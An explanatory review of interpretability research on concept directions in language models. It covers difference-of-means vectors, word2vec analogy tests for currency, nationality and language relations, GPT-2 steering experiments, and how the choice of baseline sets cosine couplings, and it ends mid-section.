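# The geometry of concept directions in language models: language, currency and nationality

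## What a concept direction is and how averages find one

A concept direction is an arrow in the space of numbers that a language model computes with. Researchers take such an arrow to stand for a concept, such as a text being in French or mentioning money. A language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. Texts that share a concept may lie to one side of texts that lack it. If they do, the arrow from the texts without the concept to the texts with it is a candidate for how the model represents that concept. Researchers can then measure whether the arrow for currency points roughly the same way as the arrow for nationality, and whether either arrow keeps the same direction from the start of the model to the end.

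### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are common words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) learned in training. The number of entries in that vector, usually written d, is the model's width. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) gives d = 768 for GPT-2 small, 4,096 for a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers set by training), and 12,288 for GPT-3.

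The embedding of "Peru" is the same in every sentence. Context enters afterwards, as the vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve of them in GPT-2 small. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both parts compute a new vector and add it to the one already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running total as the residual stream: at any depth it is the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. *StructLens* (2026) puts the same thing as an equation, in which h is the residual stream at layer l and f is whatever the next layer computes from it:

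h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

An activation, in what follows, is the residual-stream vector of one token at one layer.

Layers add to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so information from an early layer stays there until a later layer cancels it. The individual numbers in the list mean little on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every weight matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged (leaving aside a rescaling step, layer normalisation). The individual numbers would change but the angles between vectors would not, which is a good reason to study directions. Lengths are less useful for comparing depths, because in the usual design they grow from layer to layer as outputs accumulate. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer angles to distances.

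A sentence has many tokens, so an experimenter must also decide which activation represents it. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, takes the last token. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, average over all tokens and report that this works consistently better for their purpose. The choice can change what one finds. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied true and false statements and normally took the activation at the closing full stop. When they took it at the last word instead, the activations sometimes grouped mainly by that word, so that statements ending in "China" sat together whether or not they were true.

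### Subtracting one average from another

To find a direction for currency, a researcher collects texts that mention a currency and comparable texts that do not. The two groups together form a contrast set. The model processes every text, and the researcher averages the activations at one layer within each group. Write m1 for the average with the concept and m0 for the average without it. The difference of means, scaled to length 1, is the concept direction:

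u = (m1 − m0) / |m1 − m0|

The bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Three dimensions are enough to see it work. Take two texts in each group, with invented activations:

- With a currency: (4, 1, 2) and (6, 3, 4), so m1 = (5, 2, 3).
- Without one: (1, 3, −2) and (3, 1, 0), so m0 = (2, 2, −1).

The difference is (3, 0, 4). Its length is √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5, so u = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The middle number varied from text to text by the same amount in both groups, and its average was the same in each, so its difference is 0.

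To score a new text along this direction, we project its activation onto u by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. An activation of (3, 7, 4) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 7 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0. The 7 has no effect because the middle entry of u is 0. The two averages score 5.4 and 0.4. The new text scores above their halfway point of 2.9, so it falls on the currency side.

This procedure involves no training, and it always gives a direction because any two groups of texts, even two drawn at random, have some difference of means. A second sample of currency texts would give a somewhat different u.

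### Angles: coupling, rotation and what chance gives

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose that at the same layer the difference of means for nationality is (2, 2, 1), which has length 3. Its cosine with the currency difference, (3, 0, 4), is (3×2 + 0×2 + 4×1) / (5×3) = 10/15, or 0.67, an angle of about 48 degrees. The cosine between two concepts' directions at one layer is called their coupling. Now suppose that averaging the currency texts at the next layer gives a difference of (0, 3, 4). Its cosine with (3, 0, 4) is 16/25 = 0.64, so the direction has turned by about 50 degrees. This change in one concept's direction between two layers is called its rotation.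 Henry measures rotation this way, estimating the direction independently at each layer, but uses the absolute value of the cosine, so a direction that reversed completely would count as not having moved.

A cosine of 0.67 is not large in three dimensions, but it would be very large in 768. The squared entries of a vector of length 1 add up to 1. If the vector points in a random direction, each of its d squared entries is 1/d on average, so a typical entry has size 1/√d. If we rotate the axes so that the first one lies along another vector, the cosine between the two vectors is the random vector's first entry, so its typical size is also 1/√d. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) applies this argument to 384 dimensions and gets 0.051. *ABID* (2020) proves that the cosine of two random directions has mean 0 and variance exactly 1/d.

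| Width d | Typical cosine of two random directions |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 |
| 768 (GPT-2 small) | 0.036 |
| 4,096 (LLaMA-2 7B) | 0.016 |

In GPT-2 small, then, unrelated directions would nearly always lie within a few degrees of a right angle. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) counts a cosine as above chance if it exceeds two standard deviations, 2/√d, which is 0.072 for d = 768. A coupling near zero is therefore weak evidence of anything, since two arbitrary directions would show the same.

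The random baseline of 1/√d is also too low to test positive findings fairly, because the vectors in a real model do not spread evenly in all directions. Luisto computed the cosine for all pairs of token embeddings in GPT-2 small and found a mean of 0.27, more than seven times the random figure, though most of those pairs presumably share little meaning. Subtracting two averages removes any component that all texts share, but it does not correct for unequal spread. If texts differ mostly along a few dimensions, the differences of means for unrelated concepts will tend to lie along those dimensions too, and their cosines will exceed 1/√d. A fairer comparison uses directions computed from the same model and the same kind of text, but with shuffled labels.

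Comparing directions across layers requires a further assumption. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) treats directions at different depths as comparable because every layer adds to the same stream. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that two places in a network may have vectors of equal length and still need an explicit map between them before a comparison means anything. They add that a cosine, unlike the subtraction of averages, depends on a choice of inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors. On this stricter view, a low cosine between two layers shows that the groups of texts now differ along another direction, but not whether later layers use the concept differently.

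### What "a language direction" can mean

Three different measurements go by this name, and they need not agree.

One such direction concerns text language, the language in which a text is written. Kirtane and Huang gave models with 7 to 14 billion parameters the same questions and answers in English and in another language, then averaged the differences in activations between the two versions. Translation keeps the content the same, but the alphabet may change along with the language. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) separates alphabet from language using Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic. Comparing Serbian text in the two alphabets isolates the script, and comparing Serbian with Russian, both in Cyrillic, isolates the language.

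Language can also be the topic of a text. One of Marks and Tegmark's test statements, "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", is an English sentence about Spanish. A contrast set for this topic would compare such sentences with English sentences about other topics, so that the language of the text hardly varies.

Ordinary text mixes language with topic. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many simpler features without using labels. It found a feature for the word "Thailand" among those for Thai, and one for "Brazil" among those for Portuguese. Comparing Thai web pages with English pages that aren't translations of them would therefore probably give a direction that points partly toward Thailand. By contrast, *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language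 Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a Spanish feature that became more active on a non-Spanish noun when a Spanish prefix came before it, so the feature was responding more to the surrounding language than to the subject.

The remaining measurement is the step from a country to its language, as from Brazil to Portuguese. The data are pairs of words, and the question is whether one operation leads from each country to the right language. Brazil and Portugal should both lead to Portuguese, but they are different points, and adding the same arrow to both cannot bring them to the same place. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) therefore uses a relation decoder, a linear map plus a constant, which can also stretch and flatten the space. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, such decoders reproduced the model's answers well for many relations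 but badly for some, matching under 6% of its answers for companies and their chief executives. Adding a constant without the linear map did poorly.

Currency and nationality have only two of these meanings, because nobody writes a text in pesos or in Peruvian citizenship.

| | Language | Currency | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium of the text | a French text against its English translation | none | none |
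| Topic | sentences that mention Portuguese or Thai | sentences that mention the real or the baht | sentences that mention Brazilians or Thais |
| Step from a country | Brazil to Portuguese | Brazil to real | Brazil to Brazilian |

A coupling between currency and text language therefore relates what a text is about to the language it is written in. Comparing one topic with another is fairer, though slightly less so for language and nationality in English. Words like "Thai" and "Japanese" name both, so the two contrast sets can share key words.

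### The hypothesis behind the method

The claim that models represent concepts as directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write it as a sum. Each feature i has a fixed vector a(i), each text has that feature to some degree z(i), and the activation is

h = z(1)·a(1) + z(2)·a(2) + … + z(m)·a(m)

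If this holds, it explains why averages work. Subtracting m0 from m1 gives a sum of the feature vectors, each multiplied by the difference in that feature's average strength between the two groups. If the groups differ only in currency, every other term is zero and u is exactly the currency direction, but if the currency texts also name countries more often, u also contains part of the country vector. Garg and colleagues prove that the number of features can grow exponentially with d, provided each text expresses only a few of them, because a high-dimensional space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones.

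Researchers also look for directions with a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Training adjusts the weights to separate texts with a concept from texts without it. Because the weights are trained to separate the two groups, the vector they form may tilt away from the concept's own direction to avoid interference from another feature. Marks and Tegmark give this as their reason for preferring averages to logistic regression, the usual way of training a probe. Averages are also more practical, as Henry (2026) mentions in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, because they come straight from the activations, while a probe needs training at every layer.

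Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form has counterexamples, including one in GPT-2 small, where the days of the week lie on a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because showing that one feature is not a direction doesn't rule out that others are. Lee and colleagues want each claim to specify the model, layer, feature and data it covers. An example they recount shows why the choice of feature matters. A small model trained on records of the board game Othello encoded pieces linearly as the current player's or the opponent's. Linear probes distinguished these with 99% accuracy, but distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy.

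They also distinguish between whether a concept can be read from activations and whether the model uses it. A difference of means provides evidence about whether the concept is readable. Showing that the model uses it requires an intervention, where the experimenter changes an activation while the model runs and observes whether the output changes.

### Why researchers use small models

A transformer with up to about 1.5 billion parameters is small by 2026 standards. GPT-2 and the smaller models in Pythia, a family built for research, fall in this range. For each text, GPT-2 small produces 13 activation vectors at the last token, one from the embedding and one from each of the twelve layers, for a total of 9,984 numbers. A thousand texts produce about ten million numbers, or some 40 megabytes, which any laptop can hold. An experimenter can therefore keep the activations from every layer instead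 of guessing in advance which layer matters.

Repeating the average takes even less compute, because once the activations are saved, a new random half of the texts can be averaged without running the model again. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) fits each difference-of-means probe 100 times, each time on a new random subset. Henry covered 17 concepts in 29 models, the smallest with 70 million parameters.

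Experiments on a small model can't show whether a larger one has the same geometry. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 grouped statements about which of two numbers is larger by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" occurred. The 13-billion-parameter version separated true statements from false ones, but along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". The two shared a direction only in the 70-billion-parameter version.

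## Currencies and nationalities as steps between word vectors

Researchers first studied steps such as the one from a country to its currency in models simpler than any transformer. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced two small networks, later known as word2vec, that learn a single vector for each word. The better of the two, skip-gram, learns by predicting the words around a given word. Its vectors don't change with context, so "real" has the same vector whether it means Brazilian money or the opposite of fake. This makes the vectors more like a transformer's token embeddings than its activations.

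To test the vectors, Mikolov and colleagues wrote 19,544 questions covering 14 relations. One currency question is "Angola is to kwanza as Iran is to what?", and the answer is "rial". In a nationality question, the answer is a country's adjective, such as "Albanian" for Albania.

### The arithmetic of a question

Take "Albania is to Albanian as Cambodia is to what?" The method has four steps:

1. Subtract the vector for "Albania" from the vector for "Albanian".
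2. Add the difference to the vector for "Cambodia".
3. Search the vocabulary for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result, skipping the three words in the question.
4. Mark the answer correct only if it is exactly "Cambodian". A synonym counts as a mistake.

With invented vectors of three numbers, let Albania be (4, 1, 0) and Albanian (4, 1, 2). The difference is (0, 0, 2). If Cambodia is (1, 4, 0), adding the difference gives a landing point of (1, 4, 2). No word is likely to sit exactly there, so the search compares candidates:

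| Candidate | Vector | Cosine with the landing point | Cosine with Cambodia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodian | (1, 5, 2) | 0.996 | 0.93 |
| Thai | (2, 4, 3) | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Cambodia | (1, 4, 0) | 0.90 | 1 |

"Cambodian" ranks first. The last column shows that it would have ranked above "Thai" even without adding the difference, which matters for an objection discussed below.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, rewrote the search in a more revealing form. If every word vector has length 1, the winning word x is the one with the highest value of

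cos(x, Cambodia) − cos(x, Albania) + cos(x, Albanian)

So the answer should resemble Cambodia and Albanian but not Albania. Resembling Cambodia raises an answer's score regardless of how Albania and Albanian differ.

Mikolov and colleagues trained their largest skip-gram model on 6 billion words of news text, with 1,000 numbers per word, and it answered 65.6% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points when they averaged the differences from ten example pairs instead of using one. The average difference between currency and country vectors equals the average currency vector minus the average country vector, so an averaged step is a difference of means, computed from single words instead of texts.

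### Why nationality did well and currency badly

The overall figure averages over relations whose accuracies differ greatly. Levy and Goldberg trained skip-gram vectors on 1.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and reported each relation separately. They also built count vectors, which don't involve a neural network. Each entry in a word's count vector records how strongly the word is associated with one particular neighbouring word. The accuracies below come from a variant of the search that multiplies and divides the three similarities instead of adding and subtracting them, which did somewhat better overall.

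| Relation | Example | Skip-gram vectors | Count vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | Algeria, dinar | 14.6% | 10.5% |
| Nationality adjective | Albania, Albanian | 89.4% | 90.6% |
| Capital, common countries | Athens, Greece | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Capital, all countries | Abuja, Nigeria | 77.6% | 92.7% |
| City in a US state | Chicago, Illinois | 57.0% | 64.7% |

Nationality scored about 75 points higher than currency with skip-gram and 80 points higher with plain counts. Since the gap appears with or without a neural network, it must come mostly from how the words occur in text. Spelling can't explain it, because word2vec treats each word as a single symbol and doesn't use the letters that "Albania" and "Albanian" share.

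One likely cause is that the two words in a currency pair are not very similar to begin with. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review of work on analogies, lists lower accuracy on less similar pairs as a known problem of the method. In vectors trained on Google News, *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings* (2019) gives an average cosine of 0.72 between a country and its nationality adjective but only 0.37 between a country and its currency. The countries in the currency pairs were closer to one another, at 0.42, than to their currencies. In Levy and Goldberg's formula, the similarity between "rial" and "Iran" therefore adds little to the score for "rial", which depends almost entirely on the step.

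The step may also differ from pair to pair. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) shows that a relation can have exactly the same step for every pair only if all its pairs have the same value on a measure of co-occurrence, roughly how often two words appear together given how common each one is. Across the relations in Mikolov's test, accuracy was lower where this value varied more (a correlation of −0.70). Accuracy on nationality was 91.8%. Currencies probably vary a good deal on this measure, because "kwanza" seldom appears without Angola nearby, whereas "dollar" appears with dozens of countries.

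Shared names like "dollar" and "dinar" also cause trouble, because one word has to be the endpoint for several countries. Other names, like "real", have more common meanings that pull the vector away from the currency sense. The training text may also contain too little about money, as *Word and Phrase Translation with word2vec* (2017) suggests after finding currency poorly captured in every language it tested. None of these studies varied one cause while holding the others fixed, so how much each contributes is unknown.

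The mistakes show that the currency step can lead to the topic of money without reaching the right country's currency. With count vectors, the most common wrong answer that Levy and Goldberg list for this relation was the word "currency" itself, which came up 40 times.

### From a country to its language

Mikolov's test has no relation for language, and its nationality relation isn't a substitute, because "Albanian" names both a language and a nationality. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced the Bigger Analogy Test Set. Its 40 relations, with 50 word pairs each, include one between countries and languages (Bolivia, Spanish) and one between famous people and their nationalities (Lincoln, American).

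The test used vectors made by compressing co-occurrence counts from about 5 billion words of text. The context window, the number of neighbouring words counted on each side, ranged from two to eight. Accuracy on country and language was 29% with the narrowest window and fell steadily to 17% with the widest. Accuracy on capitals was between 69% and 79% with the same vectors. Accuracy on person and nationality started at 19% and dropped to 3 or 4% once the window reached four words.

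The "nationality" relation can be among the easiest or the hardest, depending on whether the step starts from a country or a person. Albania and Albanian form a one-to-one pair, but many people lead to "American", just as Bolivia, Peru and Argentina all lead to "Spanish". As with Brazil and Portugal, no single vector can take different starting words to exactly the same point, but some of these questions are still answered correctly because the result only has to land closer to the right word than to any other.

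### How much of the score comes from the step

In the invented example, "Cambodian" ranked above "Thai" even without the step from Albania to Albanian. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) tested how often this happens with real vectors by running Mikolov's questions on skip-gram vectors trained on web pages and Wikipedia.

He first let the search return the words in the question, which researchers normally exclude, and the arithmetic almost never worked. In 93% of cases the closest word to the landing point was the word the step had started from (Cambodia, in the example), and in another 5% it was the example answer (Albanian). The usual test therefore depends on excluding these words.

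With the exclusions restored, Linzen compared the full arithmetic with two baselines that use only part of the question. For a context window of five words, the averages over the 14 relations come to:

| Method | What the search looks for | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full arithmetic | words near Cambodia − Albania + Albanian | 0.60 |
| Without the example country | words near Cambodia + Albanian | 0.31 |
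| Without the example pair | words near Cambodia | 0.24 |

Looking up the nearest neighbour of one word therefore gives two-fifths of the full score. For plurals, this baseline scored 0.70, and even a step in the wrong direction scored 0.45, because the vectors for "banana" and "bananas" are close together. A consistent step from capital to country should work equally well in reverse, but when Linzen reversed the questions, accuracy on common capitals fell from 0.90 to 0.53.

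An advantage of about 0.3 over the baselines remains, and the arithmetic scored higher than both in every relation. With a window of two words, the full score was lower, at 0.53, but the advantage was larger, at 0.41 and 0.42. The window particularly affected nationality. Accuracy was similar for all windows, but with a window of ten words, far more of that accuracy could be achieved without the example country. A nationality score near 90% can therefore reflect a consistent step in one set of vectors and mostly closeness in another. Closeness helps little with currency, because a country's money is not among its near neighbours, so the low score is probably a more accurate measure of how consistent the step is.

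Levy and Goldberg had already found a case where closeness between word vectors produces a wrong answer. When they completed the analogy "London is to England as Baghdad is to ...", both their skip-gram and count vectors gave "Mosul", another Iraqi city, instead of "Iraq". In the skip-gram vectors, Mosul has a cosine of 0.76 with Baghdad, while Iraq has only 0.63. This difference outweighs Iraq's slightly greater similarity to England.

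### Matching pairs or matching classes

A better test would compare the steps with one another and leave out the search, as *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) does. The paper also shows that if all country names lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, every step from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the step from France to Beijing. Parallel steps would then show that the vectors separate countries from capitals, but not that they connect France with Paris.

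The remedy was to shuffle the pairs. For each relation in the Bigger Analogy Test Set, Fournier and colleagues computed the cosines between the true steps, then reassigned the second words at random and computed them again. Their pairing score is the chance that a cosine between two true steps exceeds one between two shuffled steps, so 0.5 means that the correct pairing adds nothing. They ran it on word2vec vectors trained on Google News and on several other sets, including the token embeddings of GPT-2:

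| Relations | Mean cosine, true pairs (word2vec) | Mean cosine, shuffled pairs (word2vec) | Pairing score, word2vec | Pairing score, GPT-2 embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections, such as plurals | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Facts about the world | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

For inflections, the steps between correctly paired words are clearly more parallel than those between mismatched words. For facts about the world, most of the parallelism remains when countries are paired with the wrong capitals and languages, and in GPT-2's embeddings the correct pairing makes almost no difference. This result for facts is an average over ten relations, including capitals, countries' languages, people's nationalities, animal sounds and the colours of things, but not currency. The average could therefore be weak even if the score for capitals is strong.

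The same point applies to differences of means. We can average the vectors for kwanza, rial and yen and subtract the average for Angola, Iran and Japan. The result would be the same if we paired Angola with the yen, because an average doesn't depend on the pairing. An averaged step can only be a direction from one class to another, and whatever selects the yen for Japan must come from Japan's own vector.

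In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) found that, for the relations they tested, picking a word of the right class near the starting word worked at least as well as adding a step between word vectors. They first averaged the step over all the other pairs in a relation instead of taking it from a single example. With skip-gram vectors, this raised mean accuracy from 66.6% to 78.3% on Mikolov's relations and from 26.5% to 34.6% on the facts in the Bigger Analogy Test Set. They also tried a method with no step, in which a classifier estimated how likely each word was to be, for example, a capital, and they multiplied that probability by the word's similarity to the country in question. This method did equally well on Mikolov's relations (78.0%) and better on the facts (43.6%).

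### A reusable step in GPT-2 Medium

Static vectors can show that a step exists, but word2vec does not use that step to produce text. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for such a step inside GPT-2 Medium, a small transformer with 24 layers numbered from 0 to 23. They gave the model one solved example, the capital of France, and asked for the capital of Poland. After each layer, they applied the model's final stage, which converts the residual stream into probabilities for the next word, as if the model had ended there.

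In the middle layers, the most likely word was "Poland". It changed to "Warsaw" when the feed-forward part of layer 19 added its output to the residual stream, and it stayed "Warsaw" after that. When the prompt already stated that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, the "Poland" stage did not appear, which suggests that the model copied the answer instead of recalling it.

Merullo and colleagues then saved the vector that layer 19 had added and tried it on other countries. They used nonsense text that evokes a country without hinting at capitals, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which primes the model to output "China" next. While the model ran, they replaced the feed-forward outputs of layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector. If the vector stands for "go from a country to its capital", this intervention should make the model favour "Beijing".

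Across 248 countries and territories, the average rank of the correct capital among possible next words rose from roughly 10th to 3rd, and the capital became the top word in 21.3% of cases. For American states, which were not used to choose the vector, the average rank rose from about 17th to 4th. The same procedure made the right word the top word in 53.5% of cases when the task was capitalising a word, and in 7.8% when it was forming the past tense. Replacing the output of only one layer raised the rank of the right answer but did not make it the top word.

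The substitution had no real effect in about 37% of the capital-city cases, where the model usually still predicted the country. Sometimes it named the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. One would expect this mistake if the vector promotes capital cities in general and the country already in the residual stream determines which one. The experiment shows that GPT-2 Medium can use such a vector, but unlike Fournier and colleagues' shuffling, it does not distinguish a class direction from a true pairing. In the larger GPT-J, the procedure worked well for capitalising words but only weakly for capital cities.

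Merullo and colleagues also tested the country-to-language and person-to-nationality relations, but not currency. With one example in the prompt, GPT-2 Medium gave the right language 71% of the time and the right nationality 73% of the time. Yet the country or person never became the top prediction in the middle layers before the answer appeared, so the model evidently reaches these answers another way. Merullo and colleagues' explanation is that the mechanism works only for relations where each starting word has its own answer, which is also the condition under which word2vec arithmetic works. But noun plurals meet that condition too, and they showed the pattern only some of the time.

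### Arithmetic through selected attention heads

Activations deep in a transformer contain a word's meaning along with other information, such as its spelling, capitalization and grammatical role. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) suspected that this extra information was interfering with the arithmetic, and tried to filter it out in Llama-2-7b, which is well above the size range of small models.

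Feucht and colleagues built their filter from attention heads, the separate units within each layer's attention part. A head multiplies the vectors it reads by a fixed matrix before writing to the residual stream, so the matrix determines what kind of information the head passes on. The same group had already identified heads that copy the meaning of a word from earlier in the text and others that copy its exact tokens. They added up the matrices of the top 80 meaning-copying heads to make what they call a concept lens, and did the same with 80 token-copying heads to make a token lens.

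The vector for each place name is the activation at its last token when the name follows "She travelled to". Athens − Greece + China should then be nearest to Beijing. With raw activations at the best layer, the nearest vector was the right capital 47% of the time. The concept lens raised this to 80%, about as good as the model's own answers after five solved examples. Word forms such as "code" and "coding" gained more from the token lens, rising from around 30% to around 80%. A control that summed the matrices of all the heads did worse than the selected heads on both capitals and word forms.

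Because a lens is a single matrix, applying it before the addition and subtraction gives the same result as applying it afterwards, so the step from Greece to Athens is unchanged. The lens does change which differences count when finding the nearest word. In effect, it supplies a different inner product, and the rise from 47% to 80% shows how much a conclusion about geometry can depend on the choice of inner product. Few of the 4,096 dimensions are needed, since keeping only the 256 strongest directions of the lens worked just as well.

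These percentages are not comparable with the word2vec ones. The search covered only the words in the task, not a whole vocabulary, which made it easier. But it could also return words from the question, which made it harder, and for some word forms it often did. Feucht and colleagues also did not shuffle the pairs, so part of the gain may come from a cleaner separation of countries from capitals. Other models do separate the two. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) plotted activations from six language models along three selected dimensions, and countries and capitals formed distinct clusters.

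Context affected the currency and nationality tasks differently. For currency, Feucht and colleagues put "You will have to pay in" before every word, a prefix that makes sense before either "Algeria" or "dinar". Accuracy was much lower without the prefix, and they suggest that the model may not recognise a word like "real" as money when it stands alone. For nationality adjectives, accuracy was slightly higher without a prefix.

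## Language, currency and nationality in one small model: how the contrast sets the angle

No published study appears to have measured difference-of-means directions for language, currency and nationality together, layer by layer, in a small transformer. A few come close. Henry's layer-by-layer measurements include GPT-2 small, but they cover concepts like negation, urgency and sarcasm. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), Deng, Hu and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B (about 2 billion parameters) for the capital, currency and language of ten countries. They left out nationality, and they looked for groups of sparse-autoencoder features that were active together rather than differences of means. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) computes directions for topics and text languages and tracks their cosines across layers,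 but only in models with 27 billion parameters or more.

GPT-2 small probably has a currency direction. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues sparse-autoencoder features, lists a layer 10 feature labelled "currency denominations", although GPT-3.5 wrote that label and it has no accuracy score. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) found something similar in a language model that isn't a transformer, where a single connection became stronger when a sentence mentioned a currency, whether as "livre sterling" in French or "British Pound" in English.

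The missing experiment would use English sentences about languages, currencies and nationalities, so language would be a topic like the other two. The experimenter would average GPT-2 small's last-word activations for each concept at all 13 depths, counting the embedding. Subtracting a baseline would give three directions at each depth, and so 39 couplings in all.

Choosing the baseline is the hard part, because some choices determine the couplings regardless of what the model has learned. The worked examples below show this with invented vectors, so none of their numbers are measurements of GPT-2.

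### How the baseline fixes the angle

Suppose that the averages for the three concepts and for a set of neutral sentences all have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another:

| Sentences | Average activation |
|---|---|
| Language | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Currency | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Nationality | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Neutral | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

The concept averages have no nonzero entries in common. After we subtract the neutral average, language becomes (1, 0, 0, −1) and currency becomes (0, 1, 0, −1). Their entry-by-entry products add up to 1, and each vector has length √2, so their coupling is 1/2, an angle of 60 degrees. The other two pairs have the same coupling, and all three are positive only because every difference contains the same −1 from the neutral average.

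A more varied neutral set weakens this effect. If the neutral sentences cover k unrelated topics, and the topic averages also have length 1 and lie at right angles, the overall neutral average has length 1/√k. The coupling is then 1/(k + 1), or 0.1 for nine topics.

An experimenter without neutral sentences might compare each concept with the average of the other two. Language then becomes (1, −½, −½, 0) and currency (−½, 1, −½, 0). The products of their entries add up to −¾ and each squared length is 1½, so the coupling is −0.5, an angle of 120 degrees. The coupling has the same size as before but the opposite sign, even though the concepts haven't changed.

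That result doesn't depend on the right angles. Differences of this kind always add up to zero, so if all three have the same length, the cosines between them must average −0.5. For k concepts, the average must be −1/(k − 1).

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this design for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large model. It averages activations over stories about each emotion and subtracts the mean across emotions. If the 171 resulting vectors have equal length, subtracting the mean forces the average cosine between them to be −1/170, or about −0.006, a negative coupling too small to be a concern.

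A different problem remains, which is that a concept's direction depends on the other concepts it is compared with. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with calm. Most of the other emotions are negative, so a vector for calm computed against their mean largely points from negative feeling to positive feeling. The vector also shifts whenever the list of emotions changes. In the same way, adding religion to the three concepts here would change the currency direction, even if the currency sentences stayed the same.

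Scherbakov and colleagues avoid this by giving each concept a named opposite, such as anxious for calm. For each of 1,036 pairs, a language model wrote a shared setup and then one story for each side. Each concept therefore has its own baseline, so the differences don't all share a common vector. In the invented example, the couplings would be 0 if each concept had a separate baseline at right angles to everything else.

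Currency and being Peruvian have no opposites. Even when a concept has an opposite, using it as the contrast can change what the direction means. Human raters checked Henry's contrast sets for moral value, causation and deception, and found that many of the sentences meant to lack the concept expressed its opposite. The resulting directions separate the concept from its opposite but don't show whether the topic is present.

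Comparing raw averages without a baseline would be the worst choice in GPT-2, because its activations share an offset at every layer. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) found this offset in the residual streams of all four GPT-2 models, from small to XL, in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*. They averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories and found the vocabulary words that best matched each average. At layer 29, the top five words were the same for all three genres, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After they subtracted the average for ordinary training text, the top words for fantasy were "enchanted" and "mystical", and those for sports included "victorious" and "cheering".

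The offset also differs between model families. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average cosine between activations for different prompts of around 0.8 in a Pythia model but around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models. The raw average activations for language and currency would therefore probably be much more similar in Pythia, even if the concepts were no more closely related there.

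The choice of baseline affects interventions as well as cosines. Jorgensen and colleagues added vectors to GPT-J's activations to make it perform six tasks, including naming a country's capital and translating English into French. Subtracting the training average from the vectors raised accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%, and most of the gain came from those two tasks.

### A shared country part

Real averages for the three concepts are unlikely to lie at right angles, since sentences about yen, Japanese grammar and Japanese citizens all involve Japan. A simple model gives each concept's average two parts: one of length g that all three concepts share, and one of length s that belongs to that concept alone. All the parts lie at right angles. With the baseline at zero, the products for two concepts add up to g², and each squared length is g² + s², so

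coupling = g² / (g² + s²)

If g = 2, the coupling is 0.8 for s = 1, 0.5 for s = 2 and 0.2 for s = 4.

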